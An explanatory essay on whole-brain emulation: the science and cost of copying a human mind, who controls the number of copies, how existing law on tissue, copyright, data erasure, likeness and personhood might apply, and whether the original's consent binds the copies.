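# Who decides to copy a human mind, and what sets the number of copies

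## What is a mechanical copy of a human mind, and what does it take to make one?

A mechanical copy of a human mind would be a computer program that reproduces how a particular person's brain works closely enough to think and act as that person would. Neuroscientists call this a whole-brain emulation, popular writers tend to call it an "upload", and some economists call it an "em". Nobody has made one of a human, or even of a mouse. The gerontologist George M. Martin discussed the idea in 1971, and in 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a technical roadmap that described eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain, from populations of neurons down to single molecules.

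"Emulation" is a stricter term than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. By this definition, a chatbot built from a dead relative's messages is a simulation, and running a thousand of them would not create any copies of the relative's mind.

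### From one brain to two copies

Suppose that Hanne, a bridge engineer, agrees to become an emulation. Her brain has to go through a scan, a one-time recording of its structure, and with present methods the scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces the neurons through them, and people correct its mistakes. By then Hanne herself, the original, is dead. (A gentler scan that left her alive is imaginable, and then she and her copies would exist side by side.)

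The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map can't run by itself, so researchers must add rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs and how the connections change with use. The finished file is the template, which is inactive while stored on a disk.

On a Monday the laboratory loads the template onto a machine, gives it a simulated body and senses, and starts it. That running program is the first copy. It remembers Hanne's life up to about the time of the scan. On Thursday the laboratory loads the same template onto a second machine. The second copy starts with the same memories the first had when it started, and none from the three days since. If the laboratory had instead saved the first copy's state on Thursday and started the second from that file, the second would also remember those three days.

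From then on they diverge, or drift apart, because they have different experiences. A computer can repeat a run exactly. *A real fly brain*, a hobby project that runs a model of a fly's nervous system in a browser tab, replays the same neural activity every time someone opens a shared run. Two Hannes with the same starting state and the same stream of sights and sounds could stay identical for as long as the software drew on no outside randomness. If one works in an office in Oslo and the other on a building site, after a year they are two engineers with a common past but separate friends, habits and opinions. Together with any later copies from the same scan, they form a copy family. Whether either of them is still Hanne is a separate question, and it affects whether her consent can bind them.

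### What the second copy costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the first complete connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on larval zebrafish has lowered the cost to roughly $100. Even at that lower price, mapping the 86 billion or so neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and having people check the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. The checking estimate already looks out of date, because newer software has cut that cost to something comparable with the cost of imaging. Images of a human brain would also take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes before compression, enough to fill at least two billion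 one-terabyte disks.

The scan and the template only have to be made once, however many copies are run. If together they cost F, and running one copy for a year costs c, then n copies cost F + nc in the first year. Each additional copy of Hanne adds c per year, which is mostly hardware, power and cooling.

No one knows how large c would be for a human, but the mouse gives a rough idea. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs about 0.1 petaFLOP/s (a hundred trillion arithmetic operations a second) and one to two terabytes of memory. A single top-end accelerator chip can do the arithmetic but holds only 288 gigabytes. If memory scales with the number of neurons, a human brain, with 86 billion, would fill between 4,500 and 9,000 such chips. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the links between the chips, and human neurons may need more than mouse neurons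 do. Still, on today's machines a second Hanne would be expensive, though cheap compared with the first.

On 3 September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes as the largest brain map to date. The project took a decade and covered over 166,000 neurons (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). One programmer then reduced the wiring to a file of roughly 23 megabytes after compression, small enough to include in a video game modification (Pinheiro, 2026, *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*). Within days of the release, other developers had connected the map to *Doom* and to *Super Mario 64*, where it made Mario jump and walk repeatedly into walls (Gizmodo, 2026). None of these programs is a fly's mind, but they show that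 a brain map that took a decade to make can be copied and reused by strangers within days.

Training a new engineer takes some twenty years of upbringing and schooling after a pregnancy, and no employer can order a thousand more of a particular one. Once a template of a human mind exists, biology no longer limits the number of copies, and the number becomes a matter of choice. It can be anything from zero to as many as the hardware can run, depending on what somebody will pay for and what somebody permits. In a market, what somebody will pay for depends on how much a copy earns compared with its running cost.

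### Where someone can say no

Someone can allow or block the process at four points between Hanne's brain and her second copy. The scan happens once, and if she refuses it, no copies are ever made. After the scan, she can't physically prevent copying by refusing, and has to rely on contracts, laws or other people's good will for anything she still wants.

Making a copy also requires access to the template. Anyone who can read the file can duplicate it, and nobody can recall a leaked file. Janelia wanted its fly map to spread, so it published the map under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. A thief could spread a human template just as widely without a licence.

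Hardware is bulkier than a template, and several thousand accelerator chips and their power supply are hard to hide. A data-centre operator, or a government that inspects data centres, could therefore stop people from running even a stolen template. This control weakens as the necessary hardware gets cheaper. A model of a fly runs in a browser tab, so nobody could restrict its use this way.

The last point is the decision to run. Someone with both the file and a machine has to start the program, and may later stop it. This could be an employee with a password, a paying customer, or another copy of Hanne. A script could also start new copies whenever work piles up, without a person deciding each time. The scan has to be approved only once, but the decision to run recurs with every copy. A single company might control all four points. They could just as easily be split among four parties who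 never meet, each assuming that one of the others is counting the copies.

### How far the science has come

Biologists have had the wiring diagram of the roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best models still reproduce only some of its basic behaviours, over stretches of seconds, and leave out neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules that can matter as much to a circuit as its wiring. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal individually and at the same time. Researchers can therefore often say how the parts of a nervous system are connected, but much less often what each part does, and they cannot yet work out what the parts do from how they are connected.

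Researchers have got further with the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring of an adult fly's brain into a running model of about 140,000 very simple neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, with the total slowly leaking away, and fires and resets when the total crosses a threshold. With little more than the wiring and a guess at which connections excite and which inhibit, the model recovered known circuits for feeding and grooming. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company with Shiu on its team, joined that model to a simulated body with 87 joints. The virtual fly follows a taste trail towards food, stops to clean off dust, then walks on and eats. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemingly confirmed on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim drew millions of views.

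Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team explains that every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory signals into the brain model, reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down to the body, and turns those readings into instructions such as "walk" or "turn". The team set the strength of these links by hand. The leg movements come from separate controllers already trained to walk like a fly. Vision runs, but affects behaviour so little that the team calls it "somewhat decorative". Learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing, so nothing that happens to this fly can change it, and two copies of it could not diverge as two Hannes would.

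In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington deliberately gave a fly's body the wrong brain. They used a trainable network to connect the body to the connectome of the roundworm, which has no legs, and trained that network until the fly walked. If the wrong brain can do this, walking is poor evidence that a model contains the right one. The paper's peer reviewers at *eLife* accepted the warning but thought the experiment was not rigorous enough. The researchers had not checked whether a random network would do as well as the worm's, and the worm's circuits produce rhythms of their own, which may have really helped the fly walk. One reviewer also asked how anyone could have told from the results whether the model meant anything if it had used a fly's brain, which is a harder problem because the field has no agreed test even for a fly.

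No whole-brain model of a mouse exists. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections, which software detected and people have only partly checked. Modellers have built detailed pieces of mouse cortex, but had to infer much of the wiring by algorithm. Their models reproduce the behaviour of circuits, not of a whole mouse. The mapped human sample is also a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Some simulations have nearly as many neurons as a human brain, but they were run to test supercomputers and model no particular person.

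The bottleneck is measurement more than computing power. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at Warwick reach the same conclusion in a review of attempts to model living individuals' brains, summarised in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience institute in Seattle, put a human emulation at "likely a few decades away". That estimate could be too late, because the cost of tracing neurons has fallen fast, or much too early, because even a worm has proved hard to emulate.

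None of this work bears directly on whether a finished emulation would feel anything. Many writers assume that it could, because they think a mind depends on how its parts interact and not on what they are made of. The philosopher David Chalmers has defended a version of this view. John Searle rejected it, arguing that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch reject it for conventional digital computers because their integrated information theory ties consciousness to a machine's physical cause-and-effect structure, and conventional chips have almost none of the right kind, however faithful the software. Dualists, who think the mind is not physical, also have reason to doubt it. If any of these doubters is right, a million copies of Hanne would still raise questions about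 property and wages, but the copies themselves could not be wronged. Arguments about what copies are owed depend on the doubters being wrong, or at least possibly wrong.

### Fidelity against cost

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) take the feasibility of emulation as an axiom and ask how close an emulation needs to be, given that every improvement involves a tradeoff. They define fidelity as how well the emulation corresponds to the person. If Hanne was dyslexic, a faithful copy is dyslexic too, so fidelity is not a score to maximise.

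Some of the choices come at the scanning stage. Tracing software misses some connections between neurons, and if connections store memories, as most neuroscientists think, a missed one may mean a damaged memory. More computing time catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and at some point somebody decides to stop. Every copy made from that scan has the errors that remain.

Other choices come up again with each run. A simulation advances in small time steps, and halving the step typically doubles the computation. Steps that are too long can make neurons fire in unison when they should not. Storing the strength of a connection in 8 bits instead of 64 takes an eighth of the memory. Splitting each neuron into more compartments tracks its electrical behaviour better but takes more computation. All of these settings affect c, and therefore the number of copies. If computing power is the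 limit, an operator with a fixed stock of machines could run about twice as many Hannes by doubling the time step, though each might be slightly less like Hanne.

Linssen and Koene want such decisions to rest on a broad battery of tests. Some would examine the network's firing patterns, and others would test the person with mazes, memory tasks, questions about private memories and exams in the person's own trade. The first round would come right after the upload, before the shock of the new life changes the personality being measured. They admit that nobody has agreed on the battery or on a passing score, and that even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. They expect competing operators to sell different grades of emulation at different prices, leaving people who cannot afford a high grade with impairments that richer people avoid. They also worry about customers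 who cannot leave an operator because their emulation only runs on its machines.

One remedy they suggest is a rule that the emulated person owns the hardware her brain runs on, as people own their bodies. They have a single emulation in mind and do not discuss what the rule would mean for copies. Nobody could start a second Hanne without giving that copy ownership of several thousand chips, by the rough figures above.

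## Who would own a stored mind under the law?

Nobody has yet made an emulation, and no legislature seems to have passed a statute about them, nor any court to have ruled on one. The few lawyers who write about stored minds have therefore had no real cases to work from. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the law scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin use the plot of *Upload*, a television comedy about a company that stores dying customers as software. Kamil Muzyka addresses the subject more directly in *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities* (2013), and IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* sets out the statuses he thinks an emulation might get, from something like livestock up to full human personhood. According to *Legal Regulation of Artificial Beings*, current law would mostly treat an artificial being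 as a computer program, though it might also treat one as a database or even an artwork.

Suppose Hanne had the kind of scan that leaves the person alive. She signed a consent form, and a company recorded her brain and stored the template on its servers. She now wants the file deleted, but the company refuses. Every rule she might use comes from judges or legislators who were dealing with something else: removed spleens, mailing lists, pirated software or deepfakes.

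### Tissue that has left the body

Surgeons at the UCLA Medical Center removed John Moore's spleen in October 1976 to slow his leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, had already arranged to send pieces of it to a research unit, and told him nothing about this. For almost seven more years Moore travelled down from Seattle to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm, because Golde told him that his health required it. Meanwhile Golde grew a cell line from Moore's white blood cells and the university patented it. A biotechnology firm gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares, and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years for exclusive access. (These were Moore's allegations. The judges had to assume they were true, because the appeal was only about whether he had a case at all.)

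The Supreme Court of California, in *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), held that Moore could sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests, but could not sue anyone for conversion, the legal wrong of taking or using another person's property. The majority reasoned that Moore had not expected to get his cells back after the operation, that a California statute already limited what patients could do with removed tissue, and that the patented cell line was a product of the researchers' work, distinct from the cells in his spleen. Because conversion makes even innocent people liable, a laboratory that ordered a sample in good faith could have owed Moore damages, and the majority feared that this would hinder research. It left to the legislature any protection patients needed beyond the duty to disclose. Justice Allen Broussard, who dissented on this point, observed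 that a thief who stole the cells from UCLA's laboratory could undoubtedly have been sued for conversion, which implies that someone other than Moore owned them.

The claim Moore kept concerns what a doctor hid before a procedure. If the company told Hanne that it meant to hire out copies of her, she has nothing to complain of. If it hid the plan, she might get damages, but this is uncertain because Golde owed Moore the duty as his physician. The Supreme Court of California noted that the university, the second researcher and the companies owed him no such duty, and a technician who operates a brain scanner probably wouldn't owe it to Hanne either. Her best reply is that customers would pay for what distinguishes her from other people, whereas Moore's cell line was valuable for lymphokines, proteins of the immune system that, as the majority pointed out, have the same structure in everybody,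 unlike a name or a face.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007) is closer to a demand that a stored mind be deleted. William Catalona, a prostate surgeon, had helped build a large collection of tissue and blood samples at Washington University in St. Louis. When he left for Northwestern University in 2003, he asked the donors to have their samples sent to him there, and about 6,000 agreed in writing. The university sued and won. The judges decided that the donors had given their samples away and kept only the rights stated in the paperwork. Donors could stop taking part and ask that their samples no longer be used, and a brochure and some of the consent forms also let them have the samples destroyed. They could not take the samples back or choose who received them. Scientific American's *Uninformed Consent* reported that the trial judge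 had read the right to withdraw even more narrowly, as a right to stop providing new samples. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in January 2008.

A court that followed *Catalona* would therefore start with Hanne's consent form. If the form promises destruction on request, she can probably have the file destroyed. Otherwise, she may have given it away for good. The forms in St. Louis also warned that nobody could recall research results already obtained, so a company with a copy of Hanne already at work would be tempted to call that copy a result. The case should also worry people who want to be kept, because Catalona had routinely ordered staff to throw out samples to free storage space without asking the donors. The judges treated this as evidence against his later claim that the donors owned the samples.

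The reasoning depends on the samples being gifts, given for nothing in return. If Hanne paid for storage, or the company paid her for the scan, they have a contract instead, most likely one that the company drafted and she could only accept or refuse. The hero of *Upload* accepts such a contract while dying on a hospital gurney. Marinotti and Lubin warn in JURIST that Californian courts will enforce these contracts even if one side had all the bargaining power, unless the terms are also overly harsh or one-sided.

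In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without her knowledge, and laboratories have multiplied them ever since under the name HeLa. The cells helped scientists develop the polio vaccine, according to PBS's *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells* (2026). HeLa is the closest thing biology has to a template, because laboratories can grow as many copies as they want from one sample.

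Her estate has sued drug and laboratory companies for unjust enrichment, which is mainly a claim to profits. In the first case, its lawyers argued that Thermo Fisher kept selling products from the cells long after their origin became well known. Thermo Fisher settled in 2023, Novartis in February 2026 and Viatris in March, according to Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman’s Cells in Drug Research* (2026). A suit against a fourth company, Ultragenyx, was still open at that point. Insurance Journal also reports that Johns Hopkins maintains it never sold or profited from the cell lines. The parties have kept the settlement terms private. Settlements create no precedent, so nobody can cite these cases to show who owns the cells. The same claim might win Hanne a royalty on copies she never wanted, but the company would still have the file.

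### Does a scan have an author?

The company might also claim the template as it claims its other software. It has copyright in the simulator, the program its engineers wrote to run templates, but its claim to the template is more doubtful. American copyright protects original works by human authors, and a scan is meant to add nothing original. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a firm had no copyright in its digital models of Toyota's cars, though each had taken 80 to 100 hours of skilled work, because the models faithfully copied somebody else's design. If that holds for brains, a more accurate scan gives the company a weaker claim, and correcting tracing errors weakens it further. Hanne isn't the author either, because she grew her brain and didn't compose it.

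European law also protects databases that are not original. Anyone who invests substantially in obtaining or checking a database's contents has the right, for fifteen years, to stop others from extracting them. A connectome that cost billions would seem to qualify.

If the template does count as a copyrighted program, a customer who buys a copy of it could rely on Section 117 of the US copyright statute (17 U.S.C. § 117). This section lets the owner of a copy of a program make another when copying is an essential step in using the program with a machine, or when the new copy is only a backup. So the customer could load Hanne into memory, run her and keep a backup. Starting the backup on a second machine would make it more than a backup, and it would be hard to describe as an essential step in running the first copy. A customer who buys one copy could therefore probably run only one Hanne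 at a time, and would have to destroy the backups on losing the right to the original. Software sellers often avoid Section 117 by licensing their programs instead of selling copies, in which case the licence sets the number of copies allowed.

None of this restrains the company. Section 117 is a defence for people who would otherwise infringe someone's copyright. If the company holds the copyright, it needs no defence and can make as many copies as it finds profitable. If nobody holds it, copyright doesn't stop anyone who gets the file from copying it, though trade secret law might. Either way, Hanne can't use copyright to have the template deleted.

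Copyright would also affect who gets paid for a copy's work. The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human created it. Marinotti and Lubin compare the uploads in the series to Dreamwriter, a Chinese program that writes stories. In 2020, a court in Shenzhen held that its stories were original enough for copyright and awarded the rights to Tencent, the company behind the program. Under that approach, if a running copy of Hanne drew up plans for a bridge, the plans would belong to the company that runs her.

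### Erasing data that can object

European data protection law gives Hanne her best chance, provided she is alive. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can require an organisation to erase her personal data if one of several conditions holds. *Erasing personal data in an AI era*, on the Leiden Law Blog, lists withdrawn consent as one of them. A brain recording is almost certainly health data, so the company would probably have needed Hanne's explicit consent, which she can withdraw at any time. One exception covers scientific research that erasure would seriously impair, and a research institute would surely invoke it. Erasure would at least be simple to carry out, because Hanne's template is a file with her name on it. Engineers struggle to remove one person's data from a trained language model, because training has spread it through billions of numbers.

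The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, however, and with a destructive scan, Hanne has died before there is any template to erase. Some European countries fill part of the gap with their own rules. Denmark, for instance, extends protection for ten years after death. Conti argues in *Post-Mortem Data Protection in the Digital Age* that digital remains need similar protection to bodily remains because both are tied to a person's identity.

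Now suppose that Hanne is alive, but the company has been running a copy of her for a year when it receives her erasure request. *Posthuman Data Subject* notes that the right to erasure belongs to "natural persons". If the copy isn't a natural person, it has no standing to object, and no obvious rule limits the request to the idle file. A regulator could then order the company to delete the running copy even as the copy pleads not to be deleted.

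If the copy is a natural person, the template describes its past as exactly as Hanne's, and two people have a claim on one file. Genetic data already causes a mild version of this problem, since a man's DNA record reveals a good deal about his sister. But Hanne might want the template deleted while the copy wants it kept as insurance against a hardware failure. Or the copy might want it deleted even more than Hanne does, so that nobody can start another engineer with the same skills and undercut it. Article 17's drafters had no reason to provide for either case.

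The United States has no general federal equivalent. California lets consumers have businesses delete their data, and in 2024 its legislature added "neural data" to the kinds of data it classes as sensitive. The law defines neural data as information that comes from measuring the activity of the nervous system. A connectome records the brain's structure rather than its activity, so a company that had mapped every connection in Hanne's brain could argue that it held no neural data.

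### Her face and her voice

American lawmakers have paid much more attention to likeness. The NO FAKES Act, introduced in both houses of Congress on 20 May 2026, would give every person a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. A person could license that right but could not transfer it before death, according to Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert*. The right could last up to 70 years after death, and platforms hosting unauthorised replicas could be liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026). Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* reports that someone who found a replica of herself online could demand its removal without first going to court. If the person who posted it objected, the platform would restore it unless she sued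 within 14 days.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, though three Republicans raised concerns about free speech. As of November, there was no sign of a full Senate vote. This Congress ends on 3 January (Goldberg, *Senate Passes Ali Revival Act by Unanimous Consent*, a report on a boxing bill), and any bill that both houses have not passed by then lapses.

The Act would do little for Hanne even if it passed. It covers a "computer-generated, highly realistic electronic representation" of a voice or visual likeness, and an idle template has neither. A running copy might have both, but the company could give it a different face and voice. The definition also requires either that the actual person did not perform or that someone has materially altered her performance. A company that claimed to have copied Hanne faithfully could argue that the copy is Hanne,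 and so she did perform.

State law is more useful. Since January 2025, California has refused to enforce certain contract terms that let a digital replica do work a person would otherwise have done in person. A term is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. A legislature that applied this rule to brain scans could stop a company from relying on Hanne's signature under "all purposes, in perpetuity". The replica law that Congress has passed is narrower. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to distribute certain intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The Senate has passed a companion bill, the Defiance Act, which would let victims sue, but the House had not voted on it when UA.News' *Paris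 Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill* appeared in November 2026.

Companies already sell conversations with imitations of dead people. In September 2025, visitors to Los Angeles Comic Con paid to talk with a life-size, AI-driven hologram of Stan Lee, the Marvel Comics writer who died in 2018. Two technology firms, Proto Hologram and Hyperreal, built it with the approval of the business that controls his name and likeness. Controlling the hologram resembles owning a template in one respect, because a company decides where it runs and could put a copy in every convention hall in the country.

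The hologram is only an analogy, though. Its builders had no record of Lee's brain, so it is a simulation and not an emulation. It contains no mind that its owners could wrong by switching it off, so any dispute will be about money and reputation, which likeness law can handle.

### If the copy is a person

Lawyers usually treat property and personhood as opposites, so an entity is either a subject or an object (Low, Wan and Wu, 2022, *The Future of Machines*). If a running copy of Hanne is a legal person, then nobody can own her, just as nobody in the United States has been able to own a human being since the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. The company would still own the machine she runs on, which would make it something like her landlord, except that it could stop her from running by shutting the machine down.

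Courts and legislatures are a long way from settling who would own a stored mind. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, sorts the reasons for making something a legal person into two groups. Instrumental reasons are about convenience, such as letting a corporation own a warehouse and be liable for its debts. Inherent reasons appeal to moral worth and autonomy. Chesterman thinks neither kind yet justifies personhood for AI. An emulation would have a better inherent claim than a chatbot, since it would have the memories and character of someone whose moral worth nobody doubts. But according to Muzyka in IEET, lawyers who consider emulations mostly look for a body and descent from human parents, and an emulation has neither. He also mentions that such a non-person would be useful for jobs that need "the human factor" in places that would kill a human.

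Another route avoids the argument about minds. Some legal scholars think a program could control a company, which is already a legal person. *Human Indignity* (2018) quotes an analysis by the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who notes that forming a new entity in some jurisdictions can take as little as an hour and cost as little as seventy dollars. If copies of one program exist as entities in three jurisdictions, each is a separate person with its own rights, and a court order against one has no effect on the others. This loophole would let Hanne's copies own property and sue, and each new legal person would cost a filing fee on top of the hardware. But a company can be bought and sold, so this kind of personhood wouldn't free the copies.

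Granting personhood to running copies also wouldn't resolve Hanne's complaint, because her template isn't running. It has no experiences or wishes, so on most accounts it isn't a person, though anyone with enough hardware could turn it into one by running it.

Courts have faced a similar question about frozen embryos. In *Davis v. Davis* (1992), a divorcing couple in Tennessee disagreed about seven of them. By the time the case reached the state's Supreme Court, the wife wanted to donate them to another couple and the husband wanted them discarded. The court decided that the embryos were strictly neither persons nor property, and that if the couple had made no agreement, the one who wished to avoid becoming a parent should ordinarily win. Hanne could cite this ruling to argue that nobody should acquire a twin against her will, any more than a child. But in 2024 the Supreme Court of Alabama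 held that frozen embryos were children under the state's wrongful-death statute, and the legislature quickly passed a law shielding fertility clinics from lawsuits. If a template had that status, deleting one would be a killing, and a data centre's routine overnight backup would create another person for every template it stored.

Templates raise a problem that embryos don't. When an operator pauses a running copy, the machine saves her state to disk in the same kind of file as a template. If the law treats every such file as property, a company can turn a person into property by pausing her. A legislature could prevent this by letting a copy keep her rights after she stops running, as a patient does under anaesthetic, and giving none to a template that nobody has ever started.

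That rule would suit the living Hanne, who could have her template deleted without harming anyone. But it would fail the Hanne who died in a destructive scan because she expected to wake up in a machine. Her template has never run either, so it would be the company's property, and the company could leave it on the disk indefinitely.

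## Can the person who is copied decide for the copies?

Suppose a legislature agreed with Hanne and gave her full control of her template, so that nobody could start a copy without her signature. The company would then have to ask her how many copies it could run, for what work and for how long.

There is a good case for this arrangement. The template contains her memories, including things she has never told anyone, and skills that took her decades to learn. She knows better than an owner or a regulator what somebody with her character would put up with. The copies can't be consulted when she signs because they don't exist yet.

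But parents also decide to have a child before the child exists, and nobody thinks that deciding first allows them to sign the child up for a job. If Hanne has more authority over her copies than a parent has over a child, it must be because the copies are, in some sense, her.

### Whether the copy is the same person

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a teletransporter. A machine on Earth records every cell of a traveller's body and destroys the body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the booth, and many people would call this travel. Parfit then supposed that a newer machine leaves the traveller's body in place, so that he can talk to his own replica, which makes it much harder to believe that he has gone to Mars.

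Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, applies the same reasoning to emulation. In his example, Dave survives a scan, and afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. If both are Dave, then by ordinary logic they are the same person, which is hard to accept when one is asleep and the other is reading. Even perfect similarity wouldn't make them one person. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) treats two systems with the same organisation as two instances of a process, just as two people with similar brains are still two people. So at most one of them is Dave, and BioDave is the obvious candidate. The pessimist about uploading then argues that if DigiDave isn't Dave while the brain survives, it's odd to think that destroying the brain would turn him into Dave.

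One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. On this view, DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Hanne's contract would then bind the first copy if the scan killed her, but not if she lived. A second copy from the same template would change the answer again, because neither copy would be the closer one.

Parfit's own answer was that people should care about what he called Relation R rather than identity. Relation R consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, and overlapping chains of such links. One person can stand in this relation to several later people at once. If surgeons put the two halves of a brain into two bodies, for example, both people who woke up would have the original's memories and character. They couldn't both be identical to the original, but the original wouldn't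 simply have died either. Chalmers thinks Parfit's answer is the optimist's best reply. He leans towards optimism, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before a destructive upload.

Of the 1,016 philosophers who answered a 2020 survey question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54 percent accepted or leaned towards calling it death and 27 percent survival, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Opinion on the teletransporter was more evenly divided, with 40 percent for death and 35 percent for survival. Both questions involve one successor and no surviving original, so the results don't show what respondents would say about the fifth copy of somebody who is still alive.

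People who pay to have their brains frozen after death already have to take a position because, as Chalmers points out, they can leave instructions about what to do with the brain. Technicians might make a series of uploads from it as scanners improve, and eventually revive the brain itself. A pessimist should tell them to wait for the revival, while an optimist might welcome the uploads and would do well to specify how many to make.

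### What her signature would bind

Suppose first that a copy counts as Hanne, at least in Parfit's sense. Then her promises and consent are also the copy's. But the links between them weaken as memories fade and plans change, so her signature would have nearly full force on the copy's first morning and less after ten years of separate life.

Copying a person makes it unclear who owes her debts. Say that Hanne owes a bank two million kroner and then has herself copied. The bank could plausibly collect from any of the Hannes, as long as it collects only once. Ulrich, in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, suggests that each copy might get an equal share of the property at the moment of branching. If a court divided debts in the same way, Hanne could make a thousand copies with no income and owe only about 2,000 kroner herself. A sensible bank would therefore forbid her to copy herself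 until she had repaid the loan.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a list of very tentative claims about AI systems and emulations, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, for instance in a reputation or in intellectual property. They reason that society already holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two copies of one mind may resemble each other more than a woman of sixty resembles herself at twenty.

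Deletion seems least serious on this view. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that people who care about psychological similarity might not mind if an operator deleted a copy and replaced it with one saved the night before. To them, it would be like waking up with no memory of a night of drinking. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) also mentions the view that deleting a branch could sometimes be permissible if the memories persist.

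That condition matters because the saved copy never had the deleted copy's evening, and no chain of memory runs from one to the other; they only share a past. Shulman observes that the teletransporter question covers only a person's later selves, which he calls "descendants", and not "copy-siblings" who branched off from the same ancestor. He still takes philosophers' answers to it as a sign that many would accept a broad account of survival. Someone may well not mind losing an evening, but a copy about to lose a whole year of life has more to complain about, even if a hundred siblings carry on.

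If the copy is a different person, it owes the bank nothing and has no property. Chalmers finds it natural to think that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends. DigiDave would have Dave's education and clearly remember the flat as his own, but he would have no right to enter it. Deleting him would be killing a person, regardless of what Dave had signed.

Consent would then work as it does for children and for patients who can't speak for themselves. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* argues that nobody can consent to their own birth, so a parent or an ethics committee has to consent for them. Whoever consents must have the newcomer's best interests in mind and not be mainly concerned with the success of the experiment. Hanne meets that condition if she wants a copy to have a good life, but probably not if she is selling the copy's labour.

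The original will protect the copy better if she thinks the copy will be her. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* points out that running on a system controlled by someone with bad intentions is more worrying for people who believe the emulation would really be them. Such people will read the contract carefully. Someone who expects to collect the fee while a different person does the work has less reason to, and the survey suggests that most philosophers would expect the copy to be a different person.

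### A year of dull work

Suppose Hanne signs an agreement with a railway company. One copy of her, made from a scan that leaves her alive, will spend a year checking inspection records for four thousand small bridges, and then the railway will delete it. Hanne gets the fee. The copy wakes up, remembers signing, learns that it is the copy, and refuses to go through with the agreement.

The railway has a decent case. The copy remembers making the promise and why it did so. Since then it has only learned which of the two it is, and Hanne knew when she signed that somebody with her memories would wake up in the machine. People who draw straws for an unpleasant job can't withdraw when they see the short straw, or there would be no point in drawing. The copy also owes its existence to the agreement, because nobody will pay for several thousand chips to run a copy that is free to quit on the first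 morning.

But the comparison with drawing straws works only if Hanne herself could have drawn the short one. If the copy is a different person, she couldn't have. She took the fee and left the work to someone who remembers her promise but didn't make it.

Even if the copy is the same person as Hanne, who signed the agreement, that isn't enough for the railway to hold the copy to it. Courts generally won't force people to do personal work they promised to do, but make them pay damages instead. And a woman who had agreed to let someone kill her in a year could still change her mind. Holding the copy to the agreement would give a person's earlier wishes a power over her later ones that they don't have among biological people.

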